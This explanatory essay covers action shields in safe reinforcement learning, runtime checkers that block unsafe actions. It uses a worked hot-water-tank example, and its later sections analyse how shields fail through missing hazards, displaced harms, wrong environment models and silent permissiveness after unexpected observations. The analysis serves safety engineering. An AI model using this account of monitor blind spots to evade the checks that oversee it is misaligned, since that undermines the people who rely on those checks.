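# How fixed action shields fail: missing hazards, changed environments, corrupted inputs and unsafe sequences

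## What is an action shield, and what does its proof promise?

An action shield is a runtime checker between an agent and its environment that, at every step, allows only actions that are safe according to a written specification and a model of the environment. Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs and hardware, and are mainly used with agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent will eventually try something harmful simply because it has not tried it before, and the shield blocks the attempt. A penalty or a warning might usually prevent it too, but a shield's designers can prove, before the agent takes its first step, that no run will break the specification.

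A shield is fixed if its designers settle its specification, model and state labels (its information about the current state) before deployment and never revise them. Its safety therefore depends on the premises of its proof staying true for as long as it runs.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and returns the reward R(s, a, s′). The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with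 later rewards discounted.

The agent starts without knowing P, so it has to explore. Designers can penalize a drone for flying into walls, but it learns from the penalty only by crashing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey in Communications of the ACM, points out that even an agent that has finished exploring and picks the best action it knows may pick an unsafe one. The survey sorts the remedies into three families: reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime, which is what shields do.

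### Where the idea came from

Control engineers have long used a simple, trusted component to overrule a complex, untrusted one. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a system that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one (Crenshaw, 2008). Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller, a baseline controller, and a decision module that monitors the system and switches to the baseline controller when continuing to use the advanced one could lead to a safety violation (Mehmood et al., 2021). Only the baseline controller and the decision module need to be trustworthy, so the advanced controller can be as complex as its builders like.

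In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues applied a related idea to digital hardware and introduced the word "shield". Chip designs are often too complex to verify in full, so they proposed attaching a small component that corrects the design's output only when it would break one of a few critical rules. One of their examples is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not switch from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. A lookup table is enough to enforce the first two rules. The third concerns two consecutive moments, so the shield needs a memory of what the lights showed before.

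Shields were attractive because a certifier would have to check only the shield or the program that generated it, not the chip. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then replaced the chip with a learning agent.

### Before the agent or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield lists the safe actions at each step and the agent chooses from them. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield lets the action through if it is safe or replaces it with a safe one if it is not.

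Pre-shielding leaves the final choice with the learning algorithm, but the algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Its drawback is that it can confuse learning. If the agent picks "accelerate" and the shield substitutes "brake", it is unclear which action should get credit for the reward.

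Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to learn from an action that the shield replaced. The agent can record a punishment for the action it proposed, or it can credit that action with the reward the substitute earned. If it records the substitute's reward, it may well learn a policy that includes unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with harmless actions. If it records a punishment, it tends to avoid unsafe proposals, but isn't guaranteed to. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because an agent that behaved perfectly behind a post-shield may still be unsafe without it.

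### How designers compute a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot water storage tank, whose simple arithmetic makes it a good running example. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The level therefore changes by between 0 and +2 litres a second with the valve open, and by between −1 and 0 with it closed. Each second the agent sets the valve to open or closed. Its goal is to keep the water warm using little energy, and it has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the level. It must follow three rules: the tank must not overflow, it must not run dry, and after every switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

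**The specification.** The designers first write the rules in a formal language. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, the overflow rule is G(level < 100), where G means "at every step". The rule for a valve that has just opened is G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open), where X means "at the next step". Under this rule, a valve that is closed now and open one second later must also be open two and three seconds later. All of these rules are safety properties, which means any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it.

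A standard procedure turns such formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and enters an error state as soon as a rule is broken. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, three for an open valve and three for a closed one, according to how long ago the valve last switched. It distinguishes only three water levels (below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99), which leaves a margin of one litre at each end.

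**The environment model.** Next, the designers model what the environment might do. The model can be much cruder than the real MDP and needs no probabilities, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows every run the real environment can produce. For the tank, the model has 100 states, one per litre, and its transitions allow any change of level that fits the stated flows.

The shield receives only a label for each state of the MDP. A function f from S to a set L of labels reduces each state to the facts that matter for safety. The real state of the tank might include the water level, the water temperature and the age of the heater, but f keeps only the level. Many real states therefore share one label, which makes the computation feasible.

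The designers combine the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment chooses the next label and the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the play never reaches a state that violates the specification, and it has to win against every behaviour the model allows. The tank's game has 602 states. Pairing the specification's 6 states with the model's 100 gives 600 of them. The other two are an error state and a state for observations that the model excludes, which count as a win for the agent.

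The **winning region** is the set of states from which the agent can avoid every violation forever, whatever the modelled environment does. An algorithm finds it by working backwards. It first marks the states that violate the specification as dangerous, then repeatedly marks every state in which, whatever action the agent takes, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state. When no more states can be marked, the unmarked states are the winning region. The running time is proportional to the size of the game.

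The tank overflows when its level goes above 99. Suppose the valve has to stay open for one more second. The environment can add 2 litres in that second, so the agent can no longer guarantee that the tank won't overflow if the level is above 97. With two seconds to go, the same is true of any level above 95. Opening the valve commits the agent to keeping it open for three seconds.

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest level from which the agent can be sure to avoid overflow |
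|---|---|
| 0 (the agent may close it) | 99 litres |
| 1 | 97 litres |
| 2 | 95 litres |
| 3 (the agent opens it now) | 93 litres |

The shield permits an action exactly when it leads to another state in the winning region. So it bars the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 and there is no room for more. A closed valve at 96 litres is safe, so the shield forbids only opening it there.

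The same reasoning gives the lower limit. Once the agent closes the valve, it must keep it closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may drain away. It may therefore close the valve at 4 litres, which leaves at least 1 litre, but not at 3, which could empty the tank. Below 4 litres, an open valve must stay open. This keeps the level from falling because the inflow is at least 1 litre a second and the outflow is at most 1.

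The shield thus acts well before anything looks wrong. At 94 litres, the tank still has 6 litres to spare, so a checker that tested only for an overflow in the next second would let the valve open. Two seconds later, the tank would be nearly full and the valve could not be closed without breaking the wear rule.

### The two theorems

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two things about shields built in this way.

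The first is correctness, which means that every run the agent, shield and environment produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. Each run starts in the winning region, where no state violates the specification. From any state in that region, whatever label the environment produces next, some action leads to another state in the region. The shield permits only such actions, so the run stays in the region. This holds as long as the environment behaves as the model allows.

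The other guarantee is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment could force a violation after that action using only moves that the model allows. Consider an MDP in which every allowed move has positive probability. In this MDP, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, no matter what the agent does afterwards. The shield can't rule out this MDP, because it fits the model and everything observed so far, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety.

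"Minimal" is therefore relative to the model. If the real tank has an inflow of 1.5 litres a second and an outflow of 0.5, three seconds with the valve open add 3 litres, so opening it at 94 litres would bring the level to a safe 97. The shield still blocks the action because it has to guard against an inflow of 2 and an outflow of 0, which the model allows.

### Shields that allow some risk

For many tasks, no action is free of risk. A drone in gusty wind always has some chance of colliding with something, so a shield that permitted only actions certain to be safe would keep it on the ground, or could not be built at all. A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities and permits an action if the risk is low enough.

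The designers choose two numbers, a threshold ε and a horizon h. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation within the remaining h − 1 steps that any policy can achieve from s′. (They write the threshold as δ.) The shield permits a if risk(s, a) ≤ ε. If no action passes, it falls back on the least risky one available.

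Suppose, for illustration, that while the tank's valve is open, the level rises each second by 2 litres with probability 0.2 or by 1 litre with probability 0.8, independently of the other seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres then causes an overflow only if the level rises by 2 litres in all three seconds, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008.

| Level at which the agent opens the valve | Probability of overflow |
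|---|---|
| 93 litres | 0 |
| 94 litres | 0.008 |
| 95 litres | 0.104 |
| 96 litres | 0.488 |
| 97 litres | 1 |

The limit stays at 93 with ε = 0 and rises to 94 with ε = 0.01. It also depends on the horizon. A shield that checked only two seconds ahead would permit opening at 95 litres even with ε = 0, since the level would reach at most 95 + 4 = 99 in that time and the danger arises only in the third second.

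*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons for using a finite horizon. Over an unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1, which makes every action look equally bad. Errors in a model learned from data also accumulate as the prediction reaches further ahead.

Their own threshold, unlike ε, is relative. An action passes if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest action available. With δ = 0.5 and a safest action that carries a risk of 0.02, any action with a risk of up to 0.04 passes. This rule always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. But when even the safest action carries a risk of 0.2, the shield with the same δ permits an action with a risk of 0.4.

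Jansen and colleagues tested the method on Pac-Man, with a horizon of ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the learning agent won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. In their largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from about −129 to 340. Ten steps of look-ahead were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent.

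A probabilistic shield gives a weaker guarantee than an absolute one. After each permitted action, the agent can still continue in some way that keeps the risk within h steps at or below ε. But it need not continue that way, and if it keeps taking permitted risks, its risk over the whole run can exceed ε.

### What shields have achieved

In early experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a robot in two small grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, an unshielded robot given a large penalty for unsafe actions never matched the shielded robot's best reward. In the tank, the shielded agents found the optimal policy considerably sooner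 than the unshielded ones. In Seaquest, the shield prevented safety violations without affecting the score.

A shield can speed up learning because an agent that cannot crash spends its time on the part of the task that earns reward. But Könighofer and colleagues note that a restrictive shield may hinder exploration, and that experience of unsafe states can help an agent to generalise. In one of their demonstrations, a drone delivers a package in wind that has a 5% probability of pushing it off course. The agent learned faster and received more reward behind shields with ε = 0.03 or ε = 0.05 than with no shield, or with a shield that tolerated no risk and sent it the long way round a building.

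Their survey also gives a reason to keep a shield fixed. Learning algorithms that converge on an ordinary MDP still converge behind a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This argument requires the shield's corrections to stay the same over time, because changing them would change the environment the agent is learning in.

These results are good evidence that the construction has the properties proved for it, but much weaker evidence that the proofs' premises hold in practice, because the experimenters mostly built those premises in. In the grid worlds, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shield a precise model of the environment. In Seaquest, the agent received only images of the screen, while the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator's internal state. Pranger and Könighofer generate the shield's model automatically from the definition of the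 environment, which guarantees that the two match, but nobody has that guarantee outside a simulator.

### The guarantee as a conditional

For an absolute shield the guarantee, with its premises written out, is this: *if* the specification forbids every sequence of events that would count as harm, *and* the environment model allows everything the real environment can do, *and* the shield receives the true label at every step, *and* the check covers the whole sequence of actions, *then* no harm occurs. In the tank the four premises look like this:

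1. The hazard is in the specification. Overflow, running dry and valve wear are the only things that can go wrong with the tank, and the formulas cover all of them.
2. The model covers the environment. The inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second and never drops below 1 while the valve is open, and the outflow never exceeds 1.
3. The labels are true. When the gauge reads 93 litres, the tank contains 93 litres.
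4. The check covers the whole sequence. The designers computed the winning region over runs of any length, and every valve command passes through the shield.

If the model is sound, the labels are true and the check is complete, the theorem establishes that no run breaks the written rules. Concluding that no harm occurs also requires the premise about the hazard, which rests on somebody's judgement about what can go wrong rather than on mathematics.

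Researchers who build shields already acknowledge these limits. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. They add that the shield will not protect against reaching a state that the model wrongly presents as harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. They argue, I think correctly, that this need is unavoidable, because if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, something has to describe that dependence.

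Modelling also remains the user's job. Pranger and Könighofer, whose software automates most other steps, still describe constructing faithful models as a formidable challenge. Outside their ready-made environments, the user has to write both the model and the code for the labelling function f, which translates each observation into one of the model's states. If either contains a mistake, the proof remains formally valid but does not protect the agent. The survey's closing list of open problems includes how to obtain a reliable model of the world and how to maintain guarantees when that world changes.

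## What happens when a hazard is missing from the specification?

By design, a shield lets through every hazard that its specification leaves out. Under the principle of minimal interference, it may block an action only to prevent a violation of its specification, so it must allow actions that endanger anything else. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues list this permissiveness as a feature. As long as the agent attempts only actions classed as safe, it behaves as if it had no shield. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still builds its shields from the "maximally permissive" winning strategy, which keeps every action that leaves the agent able to win, and says the original shielding papers used the same construction.

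A hazard can be missing from the specification for three reasons, each of which calls for a different fix: the shield's labels cannot express it, nobody wrote a rule about it, or no checker that watches one run at a time could enforce such a rule.

### Harmful and harmless states with the same label

The labels of the hot water tank record the water level but not the temperature. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres at 60 °C and the agent lets in 40 litres of cold water at 10 °C. Ignoring the heater and the outflow, the temperature falls to

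(50 × 60 + 40 × 10) / 90 ≈ 38 °C.

Legionella bacteria, which cause a severe form of pneumonia, multiply in lukewarm water. But 90 litres is within the limits, so the shield allows the filling from start to finish.

A tank with 90 litres at 60 °C has the same label as this one. The shield's decisions depend only on the labels and actions it has received so far, so if two runs have produced the same labels and actions, it must block an action in both runs or in neither. No rule about the current water level can distinguish the hot tank from the lukewarm one.

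A rule about past levels might help a little. Because a long fill probably cools the water, the designers could forbid the agent to add more than, say, 15 litres in a minute, but this would also block fills that the heater could have handled. The proper fix is to add temperature to the labels, which requires a thermometer and a larger model. With ten temperature bands, the tank's model grows from 100 states to 1,000, and its game from 602 to 6,002. Each further feature multiplies the number of states again.

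Designers therefore have good reason to leave features out. Könighofer and colleagues recommend discarding features that are irrelevant to safety, and give temperature as an example for their delivery drone. Temperature is irrelevant to whether the drone hits a building, but cold weather reduces its battery's capacity, and a drone with an empty battery falls. Designers can judge a feature's relevance only against the hazards they have listed, so if they overlook a hazard, they will probably also discard the information that would have revealed it.

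### A rule that nobody wrote

Sometimes the shield already receives all the information it needs to guard against the missing hazard. Suppose the tank's heating element sits at the 20-litre mark and burns out if the water falls below that level. The labels record the water level, so the designers could add the rule G(level ≥ 20). This would raise the lowest level at which the shield lets the agent close the valve from 4 litres to 23 litres.

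A missing rule is easy to write once someone has thought of it, but nothing in the construction of a shield prompts anyone to think of it. If the rules contradict each other, no shield can satisfy them all, so the computation fails and the designers know they have a problem. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give a method for producing simple explanations of such failures. Omitting a rule cannot cause this kind of failure. It leaves the agent fewer ways to lose the game, so the winning region can only grow or stay the same. If designers deleted every rule, they would get a shield that permits everything, and both theorems would still hold for it.

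Better software doesn't remove the need for users to identify hazards. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, an agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava. The software computes the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a state labelled "AgentLava", but the user has to know that lava should be avoided and include it in the specification.

### Harms that no single run reveals

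Some harms cannot be written into an ordinary shield's specification, however carefully it is drafted. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a policy. He notes that replacing the offending step instead, as a post-shield does, makes no material difference. Because such a monitor has information only about the current run so far, it can enforce only safety properties. It therefore cannot enforce a policy that depends on comparing one run with others.

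Schneider's example of a policy that isn't a safety property is an electronic commerce rule that a customer who has paid must eventually receive the service. No finite run proves a violation, because the service might still arrive however long the customer has waited. After the seller takes the money, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. A monitor cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone waits, because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit is counted in program steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalised the theory by distinguishing actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

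Information flow is the most important example of an unenforceable policy. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and prints 0. The output leaks the secret only if the program would have printed something else had the bit been different. The run looks the same whether or not that is true, so a monitor that sees only this run cannot tell whether the secret leaked.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of such policies. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of permitted *systems*, each defined as the set of all runs it can produce. One example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance see. Another is a mean response time under one second across all runs, since a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

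A shield can act earlier than Schneider's monitors because it has a model of the environment and can look ahead. But it doesn't escape his limits, because its specification still classifies each run separately as allowed or forbidden. Micinski, Rabe and colleagues (2014) point out that standard temporal logics, including the linear temporal logic used in most shield specifications, can refer to only one path at a time. They extended the logic so that a formula can compare several paths. A designer who uses the ordinary version can't express noninterference.

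A shield may even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may print 0, 1 or the secret bit h, with nothing to determine which. It satisfies the policy that the *possible* outputs do not depend on the secret, though this policy is weak, since someone who saw many outputs might still notice a pattern. If a shield blocks the options to print a fixed 0 or 1 for some unrelated reason, the program can only print h, which reveals the secret.

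| Secret bit | Possible outputs without the shield | Possible outputs with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The shield has only removed behaviour, yet the output now reveals the secret every time. A designer who thinks only about safety properties would not expect this, because removing runs can never break a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing runs also cannot break some hyperproperties, namely those whose violation can be proved from finitely many partial runs.

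In practice, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead. A typical one is "send no message after reading a file", which is a safety property. This rule also blocks every harmless message after a read, and it works only if the label "send" covers every way of sending something. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be hidden deep inside the program, and a guard on an AI agent with many software tools faces the same problem.

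An analyst can instead check the system before deployment. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation of a hyperproperty, the analyst can check it as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. Two copies of a system with 602 states have up to 602² = 362,404 combined states. The analyst also needs a description of everything the system can do, and for a learning agent this changes as the agent learns.

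### How a shield can increase a harm

So far, the worst a shield has done to an agent with an unspecified hazard in its environment is to leave it alone. But a shield can also push an agent towards the hazard. Suppose a delivery drone has a choice of three routes, and its specification forbids only flying too close to buildings:

- a narrow gap between two buildings, which pays 10 and which the shield forbids;
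- a path over a school playground, which pays 8 and endangers children if the drone fails, although no rule mentions this;
- a path over a canal, which pays 6 and is harmless.

Without a shield, the drone learns to fly through the gap. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a pre-shield in effect gives the agent a new MDP, identical to the old one except that the unsafe actions are gone. In this new MDP, the best route is over the playground. If the drone takes the best route it knows 90% of the time and otherwise picks an available route at random, it ends up with these frequencies:

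| | Gap (10) | Playground (8) | Canal (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Shield | 0% | 95% | 5% |

The shield has done what its designers proved it would do, and flights over the playground have become more than 28 times as frequent. This is consistent with the fact that removing runs never breaks a safety property. The unshielded drone was unlikely to fly over the playground but could, so "the drone never flies over the playground" was already false before the shield made such flights likely.

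A post-shield can cause the same harm more directly. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary but fixed safe one. If the designers happened to choose the playground as the replacement, the shield will send the drone there whenever the drone proposes the gap.

Whether the shield is beneficial overall depends on how bad a crash between the buildings would be compared with an accident over the playground, but the shield is computed without considering the severity of either. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that, when the specification only lists states to avoid, rewards are irrelevant to computing which states are safe. Designers can therefore use the same shield for any task, but they can't learn from the computation which permitted action the agent will prefer.

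Reward penalties can have the same effect. If the designers removed the shield and deducted 3 points for flying through the gap, the drone would again choose the playground. So displacement results from an incomplete list of harms and a reward that ignores the missing one. If the playground route earned the drone 5 points, it would switch to the canal and the shield would do no damage. It is not known how often real tasks resemble the bad case. Könighofer and colleagues' own drone took different routes depending on its shield, but they measured only its rewards and safety violations, and a longer route could add a harm that neither measurement covers.

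### What a handwritten list looks like

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) contains what the researchers called the first comprehensive library of safety specifications for Atari games. The published abstract lists 42 properties for 31 games, and the longer version lists 43. The researchers wrote the properties by hand, aiming for rules that a highly reliable agent should always satisfy, and described their choice as "highly subjective".

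Giacobbe and colleagues took their labels from the number of lives left, the score and the pixels on the screen. In the game Assault, a player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life. The life counter drops in the same way after any other death, so they had to read the coloured heat bar from the image to give overheating its own rule. They report that labels read from pixels took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

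They then tested agents trained with leading methods of the time. In the longer version, they tested seven agents against 43 properties and ran each of the 301 combinations from 30 different starting points. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe, which was true of 72 combinations, or 24%. Twenty-four properties were violated by every agent, and only 4 were satisfied by all of them. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (the correlation was 0.69), but the games' rewards did not cover every property on the list. These agents are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is still a useful record of what happens when experts write out the hazards of a simple world.

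More than half of the entries in the list that Giacobbe and colleagues published with their code are "losing a life". Most of the others concern crashing, running out of fuel, breaking a rule of the game or losing to an opponent. Nearly all describe something bad happening to the player or the player failing to win, and hardly any describe harm the player causes. In Boxing, the list even counts it as a violation if the match ends *without* the agent knocking out its opponent. The longer version of the paper describes the property of that name as not getting knocked out, so the written rule doesn't match its explanation, even in a game with only two boxers and a score.

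Giacobbe and colleagues also built a shield that simulates the game five steps ahead. With this shield, both agents they tested satisfied every property they classed as "shallow", meaning that any violation results from an action in the last ten frames. This is good evidence that a shield can enforce simple written rules, but it provides no evidence about hazards that the rules leave out. An experimenter could use the library to test displacement directly by shielding an agent in Assault against overheating only, then checking whether it dies more often from other causes.

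### Searching for hazards before deployment

Safety engineers have methods for finding hazards that nobody has thought of yet. One of the best known is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injury or damage, and draw a diagram of who controls what. Then they ask four questions about every control action. For the tank's command to open the valve, the answers might be as follows.

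| When could the command cause harm? | Hazard |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The tank runs dry |
| The agent gives it | The tank overflows if the level is above 93 litres |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Switching again within three seconds wears out the valve |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | A long fill with cold water leaves the tank lukewarm |

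The tank's specification covers the first three hazards but not the last. STPA can expose the missing one because the analysts start from harm to people rather than from the labels the shield receives. It can therefore reveal missing labels as well as missing rules, and analysts who list "a secret gets out" as a loss will at least discover that an ordinary shield cannot prevent it. The analysis takes expert time, and the designers have to repeat it whenever the system changes. STPA's questions also only prompt the analysts, so if none of them knows about Legionella, the last row of the table might stay empty.

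ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise from shortcomings in the design, even when nothing is broken. Developers who follow it classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the set of unknown hazardous ones by testing and by monitoring vehicles in use. This can reveal hazards that analysts failed to imagine, but rare ones take many runs to find. If a harm occurs in one run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also have to recognise the harm, and they could not tell that a tank was lukewarm from test records that contain only water levels.

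### Allowing only listed actions

Designers could instead forbid everything they have not explicitly approved. This resembles the security principle of least privilege, which Schneider summarises as giving each user or program the minimum access it needs for its task. If the drone's designers have examined only the canal route, they approve only that route. The drone then earns 6 instead of 8 and stays away from the playground, even though nobody identified the playground as a danger.

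An allowlist is the only remedy that works against a hazard nobody has discovered, provided that the hazard arises from an unlisted action. But the shield's interference is no longer minimal, because it also blocks every useful action that the designers haven't yet approved. They will be under constant pressure to lengthen the list.

Approving individual actions helps much less when an action is harmful only in some circumstances. The tank's agent needs both of its commands, open and close, so the designers would have to approve combinations of state and action instead. With 100 water levels, 6 states of the valve rule and 2 commands, there would be 1,200 combinations. Because these don't include temperature, a reviewer who approved "open at 80 litres" would be approving it for both hot and lukewarm water. Schneider makes a related point about operating systems, where permissions defined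 by files and operations are often too coarse to express the minimum access a program needs.

### Learning the constraints from data

A learning algorithm might also infer the missing rules from people's behaviour. Suppose an experienced pilot always flies over the canal. An algorithm given the three rewards can calculate that the pilot gives up 4 points by avoiding the gap and 2 by avoiding the playground. If it assumes that the pilot wants the reward, it can infer that something forbids both routes, and so learn the unwritten rule about the playground.

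The algorithm can infer a constraint only when the pilot gives up some reward to obey it. If the reward for flying over the playground were 5, a pilot who had never thought about the children would also choose the canal, and the flights would contain no evidence of a constraint. If the rewards later changed, a shield built from those flights would let the drone fly over the playground. The pilot may also have avoided the playground for a reason unrelated to safety, and the algorithm would then learn a needless restriction. And if pilots routinely fly over the playground because they are unaware of the danger, the algorithm learns that the route is acceptable.

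Learning from recorded accidents avoids some of these problems, but only if the records include the relevant accidents. If a harm occurs in one run in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 recorded runs contain no example of it. The guarantee is also weaker, because designers can prove that the shield enforces the learned rule but can only estimate statistically whether the rule is right.

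Much of the learning in recent work on shields improves the model of the environment without adding to the list of harms. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several methods of this kind, which learn from data how the environment behaves. The paper's own method changes the specification while the agent is running, then computes a new shield from the result. It does this to keep the specification achievable, so it weakens the rules, and only when necessary. A missing hazard needs a new rule, and learning won't supply one if the hazard is also missing from the labels. For example, an algorithm that receives only water levels cannot learn a rule about temperature, however many runs it is given.

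## What does a shield do when its model of the environment is wrong?

A shield with a complete list of hazards can still fail if its model is wrong about how actions lead to them. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a game in which the agent wins if it receives an observation that the model rules out, even if the run later breaks a rule.

Shield synthesis does not count an observation that violates the model as a loss, because the environment could then win from any state by producing one. The winning region would be empty, and no shield would exist for any task. Alshiekh and colleagues write that the agent only needs to work correctly in environments that conform to the model.

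The shield's construction merges all the states in which the model has failed into one "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. This state is part of the winning region, and every action taken there leads back to it. So after a single observation that the model excludes, the shield permits every action for the rest of the run. A pre-shield lists all actions as safe, and a post-shield lets every proposed action through.

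This is consistent with the correctness theorem, whose proof shows only that no run breaks a rule before the environment does something the model rules out. But an agent that learned behind a post-shield may still propose unsafe actions that the shield no longer replaces.

### A faster pump

Suppose an engineer fits the hot water tank with a new pump that delivers 3 litres a second. The shield's model still has a maximum inflow of 2, so the shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. The wear rule then keeps the valve open for three seconds. If nobody draws any water, the level rises to 96, 99 and then 102 litres, in a tank that holds 100. The correct limit for the new pump is 99 − 3 × 3 = 90 litres.

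The shield's labels determine whether it detects the mismatch before the tank overflows. Alshiekh and colleagues list only three labels for the specification, but their diagram of the tank's model uses one-litre bands. Both automata read the same labels once the designers combine them, so the shield must receive the finer ones. If the level is between 93 and 94 litres, the modelled flows can raise it no higher than the 95-to-96-litre band in one second, so the model excludes a reading of 96 litres or more at that point.

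The table follows the level after the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, for three rates of outflow that the model allows.

| Seconds after opening | No outflow | Outflow of 0.6 litres a second | Outflow of 1 litre a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 (excluded) | 95.4 | 95 |
| 2 | 99 | 97.8 | 97 |
| 3 | 102 (overflow) | 100.2 (excluded, and overflow) | 99 |

When there is no outflow, the shield detects the mismatch after one second and then allows every action. By then the agent can no longer satisfy the whole specification, because closing the valve breaks the wear rule and leaving it open floods the floor. Closing it is clearly better, but the shield no longer prevents the agent from leaving it open.

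With an outflow of 0.6, the first two rises stay within the bands the model allows, so the first observation inconsistent with the model is the overflow. With an outflow of 1, the new pump looks exactly like the old one. If the shield received only the three coarse labels, it would get no warning in any of these cases until the level had passed 99 litres.

The remedy is a fallback, which the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining for any run that leaves the winning region. The fallback can be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. In the construction described here, though, the paradise state is inside the winning region, so a fallback triggered by leaving the region would never start. Designers have to use the excluded observation as the trigger instead.

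For the tank, the fallback might be to close the valve and call an engineer. With no outflow, this would stop the level at 96 litres but require one early switch. It would come too late if the outflow were 0.6. The designers cannot prove that the fallback is safe, because any proof would need a model and theirs has just failed. With the valve closed, the tank will eventually run dry if the engineer is slow to arrive.

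A probabilistic shield looks up the risk of each action in the current state without checking whether the last transition was possible. When the level jumps from 93 to 96 litres, it looks up the risks at 96 and keeps using the same wrong probabilities. It doesn't suddenly permit every action, but its failure is harder to notice because the designers get no sign that the model is wrong.

### Wrong probabilities

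The new pump causes a transition that the model lacks. A model can also have the wrong probabilities for the right transitions, or leave out a variable that affects what happens next. More data will correct wrong probabilities, but it can't completely rule out a missing transition and doesn't help with a missing variable.

An absolute shield's model records only which transitions are possible, so errors in estimating their probabilities cannot affect it. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, one reason to use such a model is having too little data to estimate those probabilities.

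A probabilistic shield has no such protection. In the earlier illustration, a 2-litre rise had probability 0.2, so the risk of opening the valve at 94 litres was 0.008, and a shield with ε = 0.01 would allow it. If the real probability is 0.3, the shield still allows the action, but the risk is 0.3³ = 0.027, nearly three times the limit.

By a standard bound, the probability of a violation within T steps differs between the model and the real environment by at most Tη, for any policy. Here η is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution over next states and the real one. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of next states.

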